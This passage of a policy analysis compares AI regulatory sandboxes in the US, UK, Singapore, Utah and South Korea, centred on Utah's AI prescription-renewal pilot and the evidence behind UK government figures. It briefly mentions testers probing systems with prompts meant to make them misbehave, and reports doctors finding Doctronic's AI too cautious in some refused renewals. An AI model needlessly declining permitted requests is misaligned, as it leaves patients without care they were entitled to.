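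Under the bill, the applicant writes the first risk assessment, but the agency has to make its own. Opponents are therefore only partly right to complain, in a letter published by the Writers Guild of America, that applicants rather than regulators would drive the assessment of risk. They are more accurate in saying that agencies need not consult the people at risk. The public could comment on OSTP's general criteria for reviewing applications, but the bill gives it no right to comment on a particular application.

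Goodwin (2025), in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, expects OSTP to hand out "nearly limitless exemptions" to individual businesses as political favours, with little transparency. The annual report would name every company admitted, so Congress could see who had benefited, but only afterwards. Nothing in the bill stops OSTP from favouring the president's friends. Some Republicans dislike the idea too. Senator Josh Hawley told Roll Call that it is a "myth" that AI companies need such help.

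The broadest criticism came in September 2026, when the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse* called the bill an "unprecedented mechanism for broad federal deregulation". The bill's definitions support much of this criticism. They cover any product that contains AI "in whole or in part", and any business model or production method that uses it. A chemical company that used AI to control its production process could ask for a waiver from an emissions rule. Nearly all large companies now use some AI.

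The Abundance Institute praised the bill because it "flips the burden onto regulators", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*. Opponents would describe the bill similarly, but much of their case against it would no longer apply if agencies had the final word and their silence counted as refusal. An industry lobbyist who liked the bill told Roll Call that individual agencies should run sandboxes for their own sectors, because OSTP might lack the authority to make the programme work.

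### The radiology example and state law

The developer of the scan-reading software would gain little from a federal waiver. The FDA's detailed rules on device applications and quality systems are covered provisions, so OSTP could waive them. But the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires developers to obtain clearance or approval before selling most new diagnostic software, and a waiver cannot remove that requirement. For breast screening, another statute, the Mammography Quality Standards Act, requires a physician to interpret the images.

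Outside mammography, federal device law does not always require a human to read the image. In 2018 the FDA authorised a system that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. State law is the larger obstacle, because each state decides who may practise medicine, and diagnosing a patient from a scan generally counts as practising it. The bill does not override state law, so a hospital with a federal waiver could still break its state's licensing law by sending out reports that no doctor had read.

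The bill directs OSTP to share information with similar state programmes and to accept joint applications. A developer could therefore seek federal and state relief together in Utah, for example, which already runs an AI sandbox. It would then have to seek relief from each of the other states separately, and many have no such scheme.

This limit matters beyond medicine. The bill leaves the patchwork of state laws in place, although one supporter, Alliance for the Future, said it "helps avoid a patchwork of state laws". CHRO Association's *SANDBOX Act Proposed to Advance AI Innovation* warns that these state laws could undercut the bill's purpose. Cruz had tried earlier in 2025 to stop states from regulating AI, but the Senate removed his proposal by 99 votes to 1. A federal waiver would be most useful where federal rules dominate, as they do for aviation and vehicle design.

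### Prospects after the midterms

The bill has made almost no progress. Legisletter's *S. 2750* records its referral to Cruz's committee on the day he introduced it and no action since, and AIP's *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* shows no cosponsors. No committee vote appears to have taken place by early December 2026. Because Cruz chairs the committee, the lack of progress suggests either weak support or a plan to use the bill's provisions in a larger package.

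Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, said in 2025 that he was working on a House version of the SANDBOX Act, according to Akin Gump's *Chair Cruz Introduces “Sandbox” Bill/AI Framework*. In June 2026 he and the Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft of a much wider bill, the Great American AI Act. His office's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists no waiver programme. Congress's audit office would instead report on federal laws and rules that affect AI innovation, and federal laboratories would help test AI systems.

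In its legislative framework of March 2026, the White House asked Congress to create regulatory sandboxes, according to Reason's *Trump Just Released a Framework To Govern AI* (2026). By September, however, Senate negotiators were discussing a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Their draft would also override state AI laws, and many companies want that more than waivers.

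Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November midterms (WilmerHale, *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, November 2026). S. 2750 will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress enacts it first, which now looks very unlikely. Cruz can reintroduce it, but he will no longer chair the committee that decides whether it advances. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, published her own AI framework in October, which seeks a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). A sandbox could still return as a concession to Republicans in a wider deal, because any new law would need either President Trump's signature or enough votes in Congress to override his veto. Democrats would probably insist on removing OSTP's override.

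### Compared with the UK proposal

Under the US bill, a single company can apply for a waiver, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) can overrule the regulator that knows the product. In the UK, ministers would first change a rule for a whole class of trials, using an instrument that goes before Parliament, and companies would then apply to join. Waivers that OSTP itself applies for are closer to the UK model, because any company could ask to use them. But Congress would not vote on those waivers either, and would normally learn of them after they took effect.

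The UK's red lines depend on what a rule protects, such as safety, workers or intellectual property. The SANDBOX Act instead allows waivers of agency rules, whatever they protect, but not of statutes. Copyright would be protected under both schemes, because in the United States it is set by an Act of Congress. A British minister should not be able to relax a limit on workers' exposure to a toxic chemical, but in the United States a company could apply to have such a limit waived if an agency had set it by regulation.

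The US grounds for refusal are weaker than the UK's red lines because an agency that found a real danger to health would still have to ask whether the benefits outweighed it. The director of OSTP could also decide that the company had dealt with the danger. The red lines are stricter on paper, but the UK's own radiology example seems to cross the one on safety. Under the US bill, officials could weigh the risk of missed tumours openly and put their reasons in writing, provided that the agency replied within 90 days.

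## Singapore, Utah and South Korea, and what sandboxes have achieved

Some governments already run schemes like those Britain and the United States are still debating. Singapore tests AI products without relaxing any rule. Utah negotiates exemptions with one company at a time, and South Korean ministries have granted more than a thousand temporary exemptions since 2019.

### Singapore's two sandboxes

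The Global AI Assurance Sandbox helps companies test whether an AI product works as intended. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean regulator, runs it with the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that promotes AI testing. They launched it on 7 July 2025 after a pilot that began in February, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026).

AI Verify Foundation describes a sandbox for generative AI applications, such as customer-service chatbots, not the models underneath them. A company that builds or uses such an application can join for guidance on what to test and an introduction to a specialist testing firm. Testers look for invented facts, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to prompts designed to make the system misbehave. The organisers also list breaches of industry regulations among the risks to consider, so participants must obey the same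 law as everyone else.

By May 2025 the pilot had paired 17 companies with 16 testing firms, according to the AI Verify Foundation. It produced a voluntary starter kit for testing. The organisers concluded that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results, the Singapore Economic Development Board reported. That finding is a reason for caution for any government that hopes to supervise live trials cheaply with automated monitoring. The organisers do not appear to have measured whether the tested products became safer or reached customers sooner.

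Like Britain's advisory AI Growth Lab, this sandbox leaves every rule in place, but it gives participants test results rather than advice from regulators. A statutory trial in the UK would need both test results and advice, because somebody has to decide whether a product is safe enough for a licence.

The UK government cites a different Singaporean scheme, the Pro-Enterprise Sandbox, as a model. In its notes to the 2026 King's Speech, quoted in Privacy Laws & Business' *New regulatory sandbox powers* (2026), the government credited this scheme and Canada's experimentation frameworks with having "boosted investor confidence and reduced time-to-market". The passage contains no figures and does not separate Singapore's results from Canada's. It also omits details a British legislator would want, including which rules Singapore relaxed, for how many companies and under what legal power. DSIT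 had earlier cited a "multi-agency Innovation Hub" in Singapore whose participants reported significant increases in follow-on investment, but it gave no figures either.

Singapore has a clearer precedent for the British plan. In 2017 its parliament amended the Road Traffic Act to let the transport minister make rules exempting trials of self-driving vehicles from existing law. The UK design is close to this, but its power would cover the whole economy rather than one technology.

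### Utah's agreements with single companies

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and let it sign "regulatory mitigation agreements", each of which relaxes state rules for a specific company and product. In principle, any company whose AI product conflicts with a state rule can apply, though most agreements so far concern health care.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can grant an agreement only if the head of the agency that regulates the field also signs it, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Under Senator Cruz's federal bill, by contrast, the White House could overrule the agency. The Utah office cannot rewrite rules itself, so if a pilot succeeds, the legislature or the responsible agency has to change the rule in the ordinary way.

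Utah's best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company that offers medical advice through an AI chatbot and video visits with doctors. The agreement lets Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions that a licensed professional has already written. Utah and Doctronic signed it in October 2025 for 12 months, and the state announced it in January 2026.

A patient who wants a renewal first consents to take part and learns that the service uses AI. The system then checks the patient's identity and a photograph of the pill bottle or label, and searches a national prescription network for a more recent prescription. The patient answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, the system approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it must pass the case to a doctor. Patients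 can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor.

The system may not prescribe a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. It may renew only drugs on an agreed list of about 190, which includes blood thinners, antidepressants, contraceptives, antacids and vitamins.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three levels of human checking. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends renewals directly and a doctor reviews every one afterwards. After that, doctors review 5% to 10% each month. In Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, Doctronic said it would sample 10% of cases in the second phase, far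 fewer than the signed agreement requires.

The office later tightened the first threshold, so Doctronic now has to complete 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance. Under the original wording, Doctronic could have reached the threshold mostly with blood-pressure pills and then let the AI renew blood thinners on very little evidence. The office also removed the heart-rhythm drug flecainide and the headache drug butalbital from the list.

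Utah's relief is legally closer to a safe harbour than to a disapplied rule. The state's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take enforcement action against Doctronic, or the doctors named on its prescriptions, for conduct the agreement permits. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also describes the arrangement as a decision not to enforce. Patients keep all their rights to sue, as does the rest of the state government. Either side can end the agreement at any time for any reason. Under the UK plan, the conduct itself would become lawful, which should give hospitals and insurers more confidence.

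Utah also cannot waive federal law. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state and federal laws do not technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, and that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it did not plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends on continued inaction by the FDA, which did not sign the agreement. The UK Parliament would not have this problem in reserved areas, because it makes the law there.

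### The medical board and the early results

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, signed a letter calling for the immediate suspension of the pilot. They complained that they had learned of the agreement only afterwards. The state refused a day later. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) said that a licensed doctor was still reviewing every renewal, so the programme was already operating at the ordinary standard of care.

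That was a fair answer about the first phase, but the board was worried about what would follow. The office has since formed a working group with the board to discuss new proposals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) also examines whether the pilot should require access to a patient's existing health records. A later presentation to the board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, lists better access to records and outside checks of Doctronic's data among the improvements to the pilot. Britain could avoid such a dispute by consulting the professional regulators before ministers make the instrument.

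Fierce Healthcare reported the results of the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the doctor wanted more information instead, a second doctor reviewed the case. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one of the two found the decision appropriate. In the 28% of cases where the AI declined to renew, doctors agreed 69% of the time and otherwise thought the AI was too cautious.

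The 91% is a better guide than the score after second opinions, because a second doctor saw only the cases in which the first had doubts and so could only raise the score. All the doctors worked for Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation. According to the state's presentation, clinicians agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. That comparison is sensible because, in ordinary practice, doctors often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient.

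The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious incidents after about three months. Doctronic rated the system's disagreements with doctors as, at worst, a "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers who tried to trick the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

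We can learn little from these results about how the AI would perform without a doctor checking first. The samples are also small for detecting rare harm. If 250 patients have no serious errors, the upper limit of the error rate, with 95% confidence, is about 3 divided by 250, or 1.2%, by a standard statistical rule of thumb. For a service that renews hundreds of thousands of prescriptions, even a 0.5% error rate would be alarming. The second phase, with 1,000 more patients, would lower the limit to about 0.24% if it also had no serious errors.

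The first 12 months of Doctronic's pilot ended in October 2026, and it is unclear whether the office has extended it. The signed agreement allows one extension of up to 12 months, while the office's published answers allow two.

Utah went further in October, when it approved Nolla Health's AI to write first prescriptions for acne, in a service that starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). At the start, two doctors must approve each prescription. The company can apply to have doctors review prescriptions later only after the AI and the doctors agree at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases. A severe adverse event returns the whole service to full human review. A British radiology licence could use the same steps, with radiologists checking every report at first and a sample later.

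Competing companies each have to negotiate their own terms in Utah, as Legion Health and August AI did for prescription renewals. About 40 new health proposals are waiting, and the state has asked the medical board to help evaluate them. The UK would set the rule once for everyone who qualifies, although officials would still have to write a licence for each company.

### South Korea's temporary exemptions

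South Korea began its system in January 2019 and has the longest record of suspending rules across many sectors. Separate ministries run sandboxes for information technology, industrial products, finance, smart cities, regional zones and research zones. A company can ask whether any rule applies to its product. If a rule blocks the product or does not fit it, the company can apply for a temporary permit to sell it or an exemption to test it. Both normally last two years and can be extended once for two more.

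South Korea had approved more than 1,000 regulatory sandbox cases by July 2023, including delivery robots and online sales of medicines, according to Asia Economy's *Regulatory Sandbox Approvals Surpass 1,000 Cases... Attracting 18 Trillion Won in Investment*. The government credited the approved companies with about 18 trillion won of investment (roughly $14 billion at the time), 14,000 new jobs and 600 billion won of additional sales.

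There is some reason to doubt the investment figure. Koo's *4 Years of Regulatory Sandbox Attracting 10.5 Trillion KRW Investment* reported 860 exemptions and 10.5 trillion won of investment after four years of the scheme. By July 2023, approvals had grown by about a sixth and investment by about 70%. A few very large projects or a change in how officials counted investment could explain the jump. Investment was also 30 times the additional sales, and these totals don't show how much the companies would have raised without the scheme.

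Far fewer exemptions had led to permanent reform when the government reported on them in April 2020. Of 227 approvals, the government had finished changing the rules for 9 (4%), partly changed them for 18 and was preparing legal changes for another 64, according to Lee's *Acceleration of 'Regulatory Sandbox' Legal Revisions... 9 Completed, 64 in Preparation*. The system was only 15 months old, however, and most trials had not finished. More recent official totals give investment and jobs more prominence than reforms, so it is hard to say how far the completed share has risen.

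Slow reform still seems to be a problem. In August 2026 Lee Mi-na of E-Daily reported that companies admitted to the sandbox still spend a long time coordinating with the relevant ministries. After their trials, they have to keep operating under "temporary status" while they wait for the law to change. Applications to the information-technology sandbox fell from 110 in 2024 to 67 in 2025, and there were 33 in the first seven months of 2026, even though, by E-Daily's account, demand for regulatory change on AI has tripled.

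The government has tried to make the system faster and safer. A law in force since April 2025 allows quicker approval of projects identical or very similar to ones already approved, according to the law firm Shin & Kim. Digital Today reported that the National Assembly has clarified that people can claim compensation for personal harm caused by exempted projects in the research zones.

South Korea has the "cliff-edge" that DSIT wants to avoid, though it unfolds over several years. The UK's proposed power to make successful changes permanent by secondary legislation is meant to address this problem, and seems reasonable given the Korean evidence. But the shorter parliamentary procedure would speed up only the legal step. Departments could still disagree about whether a trial proved enough, as Korean ministries evidently can. Korean ministries also mostly exempt individual projects, whereas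 the British plan would exempt a whole class of trials.

### Where the UK government's figures come from

DSIT cites the OECD's *Regulatory sandboxes in artificial intelligence* (2023) for its two main figures, 40% faster to market and 6.6 times more investment. Despite its title, the paper draws its evidence on results largely from financial technology. It reviews other people's work, so the figures must have an earlier source, but DSIT does not name an original study for either.

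Further on, DSIT attributes the 40% figure to the Financial Conduct Authority's (FCA's) Innovate programme, "which includes a regulatory sandbox", and compares it with standard authorisations. The figure therefore appears to describe how quickly one financial regulator dealt with firms it was helping. Innovate also gave firms guidance and support with applications outside the sandbox, and a firm with a helpful contact at the regulator may well get its authorisation sooner even if no rule changes. The figure is evidence that help from a regulator speeds up authorisation, but it is a stretch to present it as the effect of "regulatory sandboxes" in general on time to market.

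The 6.6 figure is harder to interpret because DSIT does not specify the comparison group. DSIT still uses it as a forecast, writing that companies in the Lab are "anticipated" to receive that much more. Its estimate that removing barriers to AI could unlock billions of pounds by 2035 rests on internal analysis.

Selection bias is the main problem with any such comparison. The FCA admitted firms it thought were innovative, useful to consumers and ready to test. Its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) records that it accepted 50 of 146 applicants to the first two rounds. Investors look for many of the same qualities, so if admitted firms went on to raise more money than others, the FCA may have picked firms that investors would have backed anyway.

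Cornelli, Doerr, Gambacorta and colleagues (2020) tried to deal with this in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks. The FCA admitted firms in successive groups, so the researchers could compare firms that had already entered with firms that would enter later. Both groups had passed the same selection, which removes much of the difference in quality. They found that entering the sandbox raised the amount of capital a firm obtained by about 15% and its chance of raising any by about 50%. The effects were stronger for small and young firms, which investors know least about.

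If a firm would otherwise have raised £1 million, the study suggests that the sandbox increases that to £1.15 million, while DSIT's multiple would increase it to at least £6.6 million. The study is a much better guide, but it is imperfect because firms may apply just when they are preparing to seek investors. It also measured only participants' gains, some of which may have come at the expense of rivals outside the sandbox.

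### Whether the FCA suspended legislation

DSIT introduces the 40% figure with the claim that sandboxes "which make statutory modifications can deliver exceptional economic returns". The FCA's sandbox is a poor example, because the FCA could not suspend an Act of Parliament or the EU law that then governed much of British finance. It could waive or modify its own rules for a firm, under a power in the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, if the rule was unduly burdensome or did not serve its purpose. It could also grant restricted authorisations, give individual guidance and promise not to take enforcement action.

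The distinction matters because ministers now want a power to modify legislation across the economy. The FCA's record suggests that investors value a regulator's attention, and perhaps its approval. A regulator can give both without a change in legislation, and the advisory AI Growth Lab could in principle already provide the attention.

Britain's Digital Securities Sandbox is a closer precedent, though DSIT mentions it only in a survey question. The Bank of England and the FCA run it for firms that use new technology to trade and settle securities. The Treasury modified legislation for it through regulations made under a 2023 Act, much as ministers would for the AI Growth Lab. The securities sandbox opened only in 2024, and DSIT cites no results from it.

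### Consumer harm and AI sandboxes

Researchers have measured investment far more often than harm. The Cornelli study did not examine whether customers of sandbox firms lost money or received worse advice, and South Korea's published totals include jobs and investment but not injuries. No study appears to compare the rate of harm inside a sandbox with the rate for similar products outside it. Such a study would be difficult because trials are small and some harm takes years to appear. A government could make it easier by recording, before a trial begins, how often people make the kinds of mistakes the product might make.

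There is even less evidence on AI sandboxes. Spain's pilot and Singapore's assurance scheme have mainly produced guidance. In Britain, the medicines regulator's AI Airlock brings developers and officials together to work out how the rules on medical devices apply to AI. One product in the scheme, TORTUS, transcribes conversations between doctors and patients, and the regulator is exploring how its developer can update the model without a lengthy approval each time. DSIT describes the work but does not report any effect on patients or time to market.

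Utah has published the most relevant data, because its pilot tests whether software can take over a decision that the law reserves to a professional. But those data come from the phase in which doctors still checked every prescription renewal. A British minister considering autonomous radiology would need evidence that only later phases can provide, when the software acts first and a doctor checks its decision afterwards.
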